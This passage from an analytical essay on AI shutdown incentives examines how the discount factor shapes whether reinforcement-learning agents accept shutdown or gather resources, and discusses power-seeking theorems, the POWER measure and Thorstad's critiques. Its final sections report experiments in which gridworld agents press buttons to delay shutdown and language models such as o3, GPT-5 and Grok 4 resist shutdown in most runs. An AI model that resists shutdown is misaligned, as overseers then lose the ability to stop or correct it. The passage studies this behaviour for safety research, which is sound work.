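Raising the reward for shutdown also raises the threshold. With k = 1, the horizon at the threshold is 1 + g/c, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of g to c. If c = 0.25, the threshold is 0.8 for g = 1, about 0.976 for g = 10 and about 0.9975 for g = 100. An agent with γ = 0.99 accepts shutdown only if g is above 24.75. But the agent gets g whenever it shuts down, so with a reward this large it would also shut itself down when the operators want it to keep working.

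Some changes to the problem can remove the threshold altogether:

- If the later rewards stop after N steps, they add up to at most cN. With g = 1 and c = 0.25, a task that pays for four steps or fewer never makes avoiding shutdown better. With five steps and k = 1, the threshold is about 0.93 instead of 0.80.
- If something else may end the process, so that it survives each step only with probability q, the later stream behaves as if the discount factor were γq. For k = 1, the agent then avoids shutdown only when γq is above 0.8. At q = 0.9 this requires γ above 0.89, and at q = 0.8 or less it never happens.
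- If shutdown gives a reward of b at every step forever, starting now, the two options are equal when γᵏ = b/c. When b is at least c, no amount of patience makes avoiding shutdown better.

The last case differs from a large one-off reward. Later rewards can always add up to more than a one-off reward if γ is close enough to 1, but they cannot add up to more than a permanent reward that is at least as large.

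### The optimal policy set as a function of γ

In the examples so far, the reward function stays fixed while γ varies. Turner and colleagues' theory also allows this, because they describe an environment only by its states, actions and transitions, and leave the reward function and γ to be chosen later. For each policy and starting state, they record the expected discounted number of visits to every state as a function of γ. For example, if an agent starts in state s₀, moves to s₁ and then stays in s₂ forever, its discounted visit counts are 1 for s₀, γ for s₁ and γ²/(1 − γ) for s₂. The policy's value is the sum over all states of the discounted visit count times the reward.

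Rewards in this framework belong to states instead of actions. We can fit the fork into it by letting A lead to a state with a reward of 6 and then to one with a reward of 0, B to a state with a reward of 3, and C to a state with a reward of 0 and then to one with a reward of 4. The agent stays in the last state of whichever path it takes. The value of each action is now γ times its old value plus the reward of the starting state, which is the same for all three, so the breakpoints stay at 1/2 and 3/4.

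For 0 < γ < 1, the optimal policy set Π\*(R, γ) contains every policy that is optimal from all states for the reward function R. At γ = 0, only the current state's reward counts, and the agent can't change it, so every policy would be optimal under this definition. Turner and colleagues therefore define Π\*(R, 0) and Π\*(R, 1) as the limits of the set as γ approaches 0 and 1. In the fork, Π\*(R, 0) contains only the policy that picks A, and Π\*(R, 1) contains only the policy that picks C. The policies in Π\*(R, 1) are the Blackwell optimal policies.

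Both limits exist because, for a fixed reward function, the set of optimal policies changes only finitely many times as γ varies, so it stops changing once γ is close enough to 0 or 1. The proof in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses the paper's upper bound on the number of changes.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* applies the same reasoning at every γ in between. It defines an optimal policy shift as a γ where the set of optimal policies differs from its limit from below, and proves that the set then also differs from its limit from above. So at a breakpoint strictly between 0 and 1, the set is larger than on either side. To see why the set also changes just above the breakpoint, suppose a policy π is optimal at the breakpoint but not just below it, where another policy π⁻ is optimal. If the set stayed the same just above the breakpoint, both policies would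 be optimal there. Their values would then agree on an interval, and hence at every γ, so π would also be optimal just below the breakpoint, which contradicts the assumption.

### In which environments can patience matter?

The thesis gives an exact condition for deterministic environments, which already appears in the early version of the paper. Call the states that the agent can reach in one step from s its children. Some reward function makes the optimal action at s₀ depend on γ if and only if s₀ has children s₁ and s₁′, and s₁′ has a child s₂′ that is not a child of s₁, such that at least one of the following holds:

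1. s₂′ is not a child of s₀.
2. Neither s₁ nor s₁′ is a child of s₁.

The first option is more common. It means that the agent can reach s₂′ through s₁′, but not in one step or as quickly through s₁. We can then put a small reward on s₁ and a large one on s₂′. In the fork, s₁ is the state after B, s₁′ is the first state after C, and s₂′ is the state with a reward of 4.

If the three actions in the fork led directly to three final states, with all rewards attached to those states, the agent would go to the state with the highest reward and stay there, whatever its discount factor. So whether patience can matter depends on the intermediate steps.

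The forum post has an even smaller example. An agent can eat candy forever, or wait for one step and then choose between chocolate and a hug, again forever. Suppose the rewards are 0.6 for candy, 0.2 for waiting, 0.9 for chocolate and 0.5 for a hug. Candy and waiting are equally good when

0.6 = 0.2(1 − γ) + 0.9γ

This gives γ = 4/7, or about 0.57. A more patient agent waits and then takes the chocolate.

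The theorem is about whether at least one reward function can have a shift. The thesis also conjectures that if one reward function has a shift in an environment, then almost all do. The candy example disproves this conjecture. A large share of reward functions give candy the highest of the four rewards, and for all of these, eating it is optimal at every γ.

Some reward functions, such as one that gives the same reward everywhere, produce no shift in any environment. A function that rewards a single state produces no shift in a deterministic environment, because at every γ above 0 the agent should take the shortest route to that state and return to it as fast as possible. If the agent can reach the rewarded state only by staying switched on, avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal at every γ above 0. This is the case g = 0 in the threshold formula.

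When transitions are random, the best route to a reward can depend on γ. Suppose one route reaches the rewarded state with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to a dead end, while another always reaches it but takes one step longer. The risky route is better when γ is below 1/2, and the certain one is better when γ is above 1/2.

The thesis states that a deterministic environment has no shifts if all states with some reward r₁ allow the agent to stay put and all other states have the same reward r₂. This is true when r₁ is the higher reward, but it can fail when r₁ is lower. Suppose an agent can either pass through a state with a penalty of 1 at the next step and face no penalties afterwards, or avoid penalties for two steps and then get stuck in another state with a penalty of 1 per step. The total discounted penalty is γ for the first option and γ³/(1 − γ) for the second. These are equal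 at γ ≈ 0.62, and above that value the agent is patient enough to prefer the early penalty. The example meets the thesis's condition if the agent can also stay put in the first penalised state, which doesn't change the comparison.

The thesis shows that when a reward function has no shifts and the best next state is always unique, the greedy policy, which maximizes only the next reward, is optimal at every γ. Patience makes no difference in these cases because the agent gains nothing by planning ahead.

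### A low discount factor does not guarantee safe behaviour

The main problem with keeping γ low as a safety measure is that the breakpoints depend on the rewards. With the fork's rewards, an agent at γ = 0.4 accepts shutdown, and later rewards are worth too little to change this. But for any agent that gathers resources because it is patient, there is an impatient agent with a different reward function that does the same.

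The construction is short. Let V\* be the optimal value function for rewards r and discount factor γ, and let γ′ be another discount factor. Define new rewards

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ − γ′) · E[V\*(next state)]

If γ′ is lower than γ, the new rewards pay the agent immediately for the part of the future that the lower discount factor would otherwise ignore. Now add γ′ · E[V\*(next state)] to both sides:

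r′(s, a) + γ′ · E[V\*(next state)] = r(s, a) + γ · E[V\*(next state)]

The right side is the value of action a in the original problem, and by the Bellman equation its maximum over actions is V\*(s). So V\* also solves the Bellman equation for r′ and γ′. That equation has only one solution, so V\* is the optimal value function of the new problem too. Every action has the same value as before, so the set of optimal policies is the same.

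When γ = 0.9, gathering resources is optimal at the fork, and the states after A, B and C have values 0, 30 and 40. The next table gives the new rewards for an agent with γ′ = 0.5 and a completely myopic agent with γ′ = 0.

| Situation | Reward for γ = 0.9 | for γ′ = 0.5 | for γ′ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Choosing B | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| Choosing C | 0 | 16 | 36 |
| Each later step after B | 3 | 15 | 30 |
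| Each later step after C | 4 | 20 | 40 |

The myopic agent compares 6, 30 and 36, and gathers resources. It does this without looking ahead, because the reward for C already includes the value of what C will make possible. Something similar can happen without the formula if an evaluator scores each action by how promising it looks for the long run. The rewards then reflect the evaluator's patience, even when γ is low.

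One remaining advantage of a low γ is that it makes an optimal agent easier to predict. At γ = 0, the operators can predict its actions by comparing the immediate rewards in each state, without working out the consequences. They only need to check that shutdown has the highest immediate reward wherever they want the agent to accept it. At γ = 0.9, they couldn't tell from this check whether the agent would accept shutdown.

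The transfer also works from a low discount factor to a high one. At γ = 0.3, the agent in the fork accepts shutdown. If we carry this behaviour over to γ′ = 0.99, the new reward stays at 6 for A but falls to about 0.043 per step for B. For C, it is about −3.94 at first and about 0.057 at each later step. The agent then accepts shutdown despite its horizon of 100 steps, so a high γ alone does not make an agent dangerous.

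But this agent is close to a breakpoint. With these rewards, it keeps working above about γ = 0.9929 and gathers resources above about γ = 0.9964. The policy changes that originally occurred at 1/2 and 3/4 now occur between 0.99 and 1. By contrast, the rewards built for the myopic agent make C optimal at every γ. The transfer reproduces the optimal policy set only at the chosen γ′ and can move or remove breakpoints elsewhere.

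### What the transfer requires

If rewards can depend on actions, a simpler way to make a policy optimal at every γ is to give a reward of 0 for each action the policy takes and −1 for every other action. Unlike this method, the transfer also keeps the values of the non-optimal actions, so it preserves how much value each mistake loses.

Turner and colleagues prove their version for rewards that depend only on the state, where the simpler method is not available. They let γ and γ′ be any numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and set

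R′(s) = V\*(s) − γ′ · max E[V\*(next state)]

The maximum is over the actions available in s. The new reward equals the old reward plus (γ − γ′) times this maximum, so it has the same form as before, but all actions in a state now get the same added reward. The order of the actions still does not change, because at any positive discount factor it depends only on the expected V\* of the next state.

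At γ′ = 0, optimal policies for state-based rewards must be defined as a limit as γ′ approaches 0. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* uses V\* itself as the new reward function and shows that every policy in this limit was also optimal in the original problem. The two sets of policies are equal for almost all reward functions, but when there are ties, the limit can leave out some of the original optimal policies.

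In the fork, B and C are both worth 12 at γ = 3/4. With action-based rewards, transferring this to γ′ = 0 gives both an immediate reward of 12, so they still tie. But each later step now gives a reward of 12 after B and 16 after C. The agent strictly prefers C at any γ′ above 0, so B is optimal at γ′ = 0 but not in the limit as γ′ approaches 0.

The thesis also proves that γ does not affect which sets of policies can be optimal. If a set of policies is the optimal policy set for some state-based reward function at one discount factor between 0 and 1, then at any other discount factor in that range, some state-based reward function also makes it the optimal set. Whether such a reward function exists depends on whether the policies rank the next states consistently. For example, suppose that two states offer a choice between the same two next states, "off" and "working". No state-based reward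 function makes it uniquely optimal to choose "off" in one and "working" in the other, at any γ.

The theorem in the thesis includes the limit γ = 1 as well, but a small example shows that this part is wrong. Consider these three states:

- "Working" has a reward of w at every step forever.
- "Off" has a reward of o at every step forever.
- "Bonus" has a reward of f once and then leads to "off".

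In one situation the agent chooses between "bonus" and "working", and in another between "off" and "working". Suppose we want it to take the bonus in the first situation and keep working in the second. At γ = 1/2, rewards of w = 1 for "working", o = 0 for "off" and f = 3 for "bonus" achieve this, since the three states are then worth 2, 0 and 3 respectively.

For the same policy to be the only Blackwell optimal one, "working" has to be better than "off" for all γ close to 1, so w must be greater than o. But the bonus is then better than working only if

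f > o + (w − o)/(1 − γ)

The right side grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no fixed f is large enough for every γ close to 1. The one-off shutdown reward has the same problem. For any given γ below 1, a large enough bonus makes the agent accept shutdown, but no single bonus works for all γ close to 1.

### What can we learn from watching an agent accept shutdown?

An agent that accepts shutdown may be impatient, or its rewards may favour shutdown. Skalse and Abate describe this ambiguity as one of the central difficulties of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour. Many reward functions can lead to the same policy, and if γ is also unknown, even more explanations fit the same behaviour.

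The difference matters if engineers raise γ, say from 0.49 to 0.51 to improve performance on long tasks. An agent with the fork's original rewards would stop accepting shutdown, while an agent with the rewards transferred to γ′ = 0.99 would still accept it. Both agents accept shutdown at γ = 0.49, so testing them at that value would not reveal the difference.

One could instead try to remove the agent's preference about how long it runs. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) proposes reward functions that encourage an agent to vary the length of its run across a series of short episodes. The agent cannot tell the episodes apart, so it cannot plan to alternate between lengths. The optimal policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much reward as possible for that length.

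In the fork, this idea would remove the agent's preference between A, which ends the run, and the other two actions. The breakpoint at γ = 1/2 would disappear, because it comes from comparing a short run with an endless one. B and C both run forever, so the agent could still prefer one to the other, and it would still switch from working to gathering resources at γ = 3/4.

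## Do the jumps survive uncertainty about the reward and imperfect optimisation?

The shutdown examples assume that the agent has a known reward function and always finds the best policy. In practice, engineers may not know exactly what a trained system pursues, and the system may make mistakes. Either problem can make an abrupt change in policy look gradual.

### Averaging over rewards

Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 1 now and nothing after, while survival gives nothing now and r at every later step. Let r be equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Survival is worth r/ρ, so it is better when r > ρ. By the threshold formula, an agent with a given r switches at γ = 1/(1 + r).

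The share of rewards that favour survival is therefore 1 − ρ, or

(2γ − 1)/γ

for γ above 1/2, and 0 below that. It is 0.75 at γ = 0.8 and approaches 1 as γ does. Each agent jumps, but the share rises smoothly because only one value of r switches at any given γ, and a single value has probability 0.

If the reward has only finitely many possible values, the curve rises in steps. With five equally likely values of r (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), the share rises by 20 percentage points at each of γ = 0.5, 0.556, 0.625, 0.714 and 0.833. If engineers are 30% sure that r is exactly 0.25 and otherwise consider all values equally likely, the curve is smooth except for a jump of 30 percentage points at γ = 0.8.

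The smoothing is not special to this example. Take any finite MDP with rewards attached to states, and draw the rewards from a distribution with a density, so that no single reward function or other set of zero volume has positive probability. At a fixed γ strictly between 0 and 1, the formula used earlier to transfer policies between discount factors,

R(s) = V\*(s) − γ · max E[V\*(next state)]

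turns each possible list of optimal values into exactly one reward function. Two actions with different transition probabilities tie only if the optimal values satisfy a certain linear equation. The lists that satisfy it have zero volume, and so do the corresponding reward functions, because the formula stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. The probability that a reward function has a breakpoint at this exact γ is therefore 0, and the share of rewards that favour an action cannot jump there.

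### The curve depends on which rewards are likely

The next table compares three assumptions about r. In the last column, r lies between one millionth and 1 and is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range, such as 0.001 to 0.01 or 0.1 to 1.

| γ | ρ | Favour survival: r uniform | Five candidates | Powers of ten equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% | 40% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 80% | 10% |
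| 0.9 | 0.11 | 89% | 100% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 99% | 100% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 100% | 50% |

At γ = 0.99, almost every agent avoids shutdown under the first assumed distribution, but only a third do under the last. Unless we have some reason to prefer one distribution, we can infer little about real systems from these percentages.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* tries to avoid this choice. It takes any reward function and considers every permutation of its rewards among the states. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of those after another, with different states in the same arrangement. Then, under some further conditions, at least as many permutations favour the action with more options as favour the other. This result holds at every γ, so it does not depend on where the breakpoints are.

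Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we can learn little about any particular agent from such a count, because an agent acts on its own rewards and not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how one defines the states. If we replace the shutdown state with a large enough network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave, the same theorem implies that most rearrangements favour entering the network.

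Suppose a very patient agent can settle in one shutdown state or in any of three other states, with independent rewards from the same continuous distribution. Shutdown is best with probability 1/4. If nine sheep-counting states replace the shutdown state, the probability that the agent chooses one of them is 9/12. Simple counting no longer works if the agent values all nine about equally, as a sensible agent arguably would, because the rewards are then not independent.

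### No single threshold for every reward

The shutdown threshold, 1/(1 + r), approaches 1 as r approaches 0. At any γ below 1, agents with r below ρ still accept shutdown, so no discount factor below 1 is above the Blackwell threshold of every reward.

For each reward, the optimal policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. But if there are infinitely many possible rewards, there may be no single threshold below 1 that works for all of them.

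Turner and colleagues prove the weaker statement that the probability that an action is optimal converges as γ approaches 1, and that it differs from its limit by at most δ(γ), the probability that a reward function has a breakpoint at γ or above. Each reward function has finitely many breakpoints, so δ(γ) falls to 0 as γ approaches 1. In the example with uniform r, δ(γ) equals ρ, so it is 25% at γ = 0.8 and about 1% at γ = 0.99. It can fall much more slowly under other distributions, as the last column of the table shows.

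With finitely many rewards or problems, the highest of their thresholds works for all of them. Ayoub and colleagues make this point about training a language model on a finite set of questions, each its own MDP. With all possible tasks, there is again no threshold that works for every one. Marcus Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* states that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

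The same issue affects Krakovna and Kramar's (2023) theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider an agent that faces a choice about shutdown outside its training data. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in training. They take a reward function that makes shutdown optimal and swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state, to which some policy is sure to return. After the swap, shutdown is no longer optimal if γ is high enough. With many recurrent states, each reward function that makes shutdown optimal has many equally likely counterparts that do not.

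How high γ must be can depend on the rewards. Suppose the shutdown state gives a reward of a per step, and the recurrent state gives a reward of b per step but takes one extra, unrewarded step to reach. After the two rewards are swapped, avoiding shutdown is better if γa is greater than b. This requires γ above 0.5 if b is half of a, but above 0.99 if b is 99% of a. Thorstad suggests making the set of reward functions finite by bounding and rounding the rewards, which would also guarantee a common threshold.

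Thorstad mainly objects to the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely, which would mean that we can't learn anything from training about behaviour in new states. But a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, what a model learns about following requests may carry over to a new shutdown request.

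### POWER

The share of rewards that favour an action depends only on which option is better, not on how much better it is. Turner and colleagues also define POWER, which measures how much reward an agent can expect to obtain from a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot influence that reward. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³, …, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by this sum gives an average reward per step, which stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

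Suppose the rewards of all states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, its current state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

POWER can also vary with γ. Suppose the agent can stay in its current state or visit a neighbouring state that it must leave again immediately. Its POWER is then

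(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

This falls from 0.67 near γ = 0 to 0.58 near γ = 1. A very impatient agent cares only about the next step, when it can choose freely between the two states. A patient agent also cares about later steps, and it can be in the neighbouring state on at most every other one.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is Lipschitz continuous for γ between 0 and 1, inclusive, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in γ. For a fixed policy, (1 − γ) times the value is a ratio of polynomials in γ. The value may grow like 1/(1 − γ), but the factor 1 − γ cancels this growth, so the slope stays bounded. One bound covers all policies and states because there are finitely many of them. Taking the best policy for each reward function, then averaging over bounded reward functions, cannot make the result change faster than this bound allows.

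POWER therefore cannot jump, even where the optimal policy does. This is true even without any averaging. In the state-based version of the fork, with its one known reward function, the POWER of the start is the largest of

6(1 − γ), 3 and 4γ

It falls from 6 to 3 as γ rises to 1/2, stays at 3 until γ = 3/4 and then rises towards 4. The agent's action changes abruptly at both breakpoints, but POWER, like the optimal value, only has kinks there, so a continuous POWER curve is not evidence that behaviour changes gradually.

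POWER also doesn't determine which action is usually best. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples at γ = 1, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east to one with POWER 2/3, but north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3. POWER averages over reward functions, so large gains under a few can outweigh small losses under many.

Continuity does help prove claims about γ near 1. If one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, the same is true at every γ close enough to 1. The Lipschitz bound, unlike the Blackwell threshold, is the same for all reward functions up to a fixed size. In the example with r between 0 and 1, the best possible reward per step at γ is the larger of 1 − γ and γr. At γ = 0.99, this is within 0.01 of its limit, r, for every r, although agents with r below about 0.0101 still choose shutdown.

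### Agents that are only nearly optimal

Near a breakpoint, choosing the wrong action loses little value, so a near-optimal agent may switch too early or too late. In the fork, suppose an agent accepts any action whose value is within 0.5 of the best. Action A is worth 6 and B is worth 3/(1 − γ), so the agent accepts both when 3/(1 − γ) is between 5.5 and 6.5. It may switch from A to B anywhere between γ ≈ 0.455 and γ ≈ 0.538.

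| Accepted loss | A to B (exactly 0.5) | B to C (exactly 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.492 to 0.508 | 0.744 to 0.756 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 to 0.538 | 0.714 to 0.778 |
| 1 | 0.400 to 0.571 | 0.667 to 0.800 |

The agent must still choose optimally outside these windows, but inside them its choice depends on its particular errors. A deterministic agent could jump once in the window or switch back and forth several times. If many agents misjudge the difference between A and B by amounts spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the share that chooses B rises continuously with γ and is 62% at γ = 0.51. The softmax rule produces a similar curve for a single agent by making its choices random.

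An imperfect agent's value can jump as γ changes, unlike an optimal agent's. If it keeps choosing A until γ ≈ 0.538 and then switches to B, its value rises from 6 to 6.5 at that point. So although POWER is continuous, the version that Turner and colleagues also define for agents that make mistakes may not be.

The example for this version shows that mistakes can also change which states give an agent more control. From one state, the agent can easily reach two final states. From another, it can reach three, but reaching two of them requires finding, for each, one particular action among an astronomical number. A perfect planner has more POWER in the second state. A learner that has not found either special action can reach only one final state from there, so it has more control in the first.

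For discount factors near 1, the effect of imperfect optimisation depends on whether one measures the loss in total or per step. In the earlier example, suppose survival gives a reward of r = 0.01 per step. An optimal agent then switches at γ ≈ 0.990. An agent that accepts a total discounted loss of 0.5 may switch at any γ between 0.980 and 0.993. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.02 per step never has to switch, because survival is better than shutdown by at most 0.01 per step.

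The gap in value between the best action and another can also shrink as γ rises. In the extended fork, action E is the only Blackwell optimal action, but it beats C by 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. An agent with any fixed tolerance would therefore accept C at every γ close enough to 1. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) discusses a related difficulty in environments where rewards can occur only during an opening phase. Its bounds on the gap between the best action and the others shrink to 0 as γ approaches 1. It recommends treating these problems as undiscounted tasks of fixed length.

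Small mistakes can also add up. If every action an agent takes has a reduced cost of at least −ε relative to an optimal policy, the formula for comparing policies bounds its total loss by ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 but 1 at γ = 0.99. A more patient agent can therefore be further from optimal with the same ε, and its switching window can be wider.

### Experiments on trained agents

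A direct test would train agents at many discount factors, keeping the rewards and environment the same, and record how often they avoid shutdown. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or a similar one for gathering resources or keeping options open. Existing experiments either vary γ but measure something else, or measure shutdown behaviour but do not report varying γ.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses an environment suitable for studying this question, the Off-Switch gridworld. The agent walks to a goal through a corridor where an interruption may stop it permanently, but it can prevent the interruption by first pressing a button. The experiment keeps γ at 0.99 and ends each episode after at most 100 steps.

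Suppose that, in this kind of task, only reaching the goal gives a reward, the chance of interruption is 1/2, and pressing the button takes k extra steps. In theory, pressing it is then better when γᵏ is above 1/2. The breakpoint is at γ ≈ 0.84 for a detour of 4 steps and at γ ≈ 0.93 for one of 10. At γ = 0.99, even a detour of 68 steps would be worthwhile if the episode were long enough, so a single run at 0.99 cannot show where the policy changes.

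Samiei and colleagues vary γ in gridworlds, but they measure rewards collected rather than shutdown behaviour. When agents collected scattered rewards, short horizons worked best, although each episode could last 5,000 steps. In the task of reaching a goal while avoiding lava, the best horizons ranged from 32 to 512 steps. An exact planner should not collect less total reward when given a longer horizon that better matches that objective. The results therefore probably also reflect how γ affects learning, which would complicate any test of shutdown behaviour. To separate the effect on learning from the effect on the optimal policy, one could compute that policy at each γ and compare it with the trained agent's behaviour.

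POWERplay, a tool that Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI released in 2022, measures incentives to seek power in gridworlds, including some with several agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites it as evidence that these incentives are measurable, but leaves open whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, come closer to measuring shutdown avoidance in trained systems. They trained gridworld agents and language models with the kind of reward described earlier, which encourages an agent to vary the length of its runs.

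In the gridworlds, agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In one example Thorstad describes, the run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Agents with a standard reward often learn to press it and collect more coins. The new reward makes them choose between the two lengths at random, so they collect fewer coins on average. Thorstad considers this a drawback of the method, because users sometimes want a longer run.

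The language models also faced a situation unlike their training, in which they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. According to a summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* on the forum LessWrong, the results were:

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown: before | after | Prompts where this was the likeliest choice: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 | 0.30 | 59% | 1% |
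| Llama | 0.42 | 0.23 | 53% | 0% |

So training can change these choices substantially, but the average probabilities stayed well above 0. The comparison also changes the reward rather than γ, so it does not test whether there are breakpoints. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* suggests a different role for γ in this method, which is to make an agent finish tasks sooner within a run of a given length, while the rest of the reward removes the preference between lengths.

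### The γ used in training and a language model's patience

A more basic problem for language models is that the γ engineers choose need not describe how the trained model weighs the future, since they may choose it just to help the algorithm converge.

The number also refers to steps in training, which may have little to do with time in the world. In the experiments by Ayoub and colleagues, for example, a step was a single token. Even the undiscounted runs did not train the models to optimise for the distant future, because responses could contain at most 786, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, depending on the training problems, and nothing after the response affected the reward.

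A language model also learns from text before any such training begins. That stage uses no discount factor, and the text contains both hasty decisions and plans that cover decades. A model can therefore write a ten-year plan after training on episodes that last a few minutes. Turner objects to treating reward as what a trained policy optimises, and *The Veto Variable* also cites this objection. It applies to γ too, since γ is part of the training objective.

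Shutdown behaviour can change greatly without any change in γ. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%.

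The models' training was the same in all these tests, so the differences came from the wording of the prompt. One therefore cannot predict a language model's response to shutdown from its training discount factor alone. γ may still matter, since nobody varied it. To learn how such a model trades off the present and the future, one would have to test its choices directly, with different delays and instructions.
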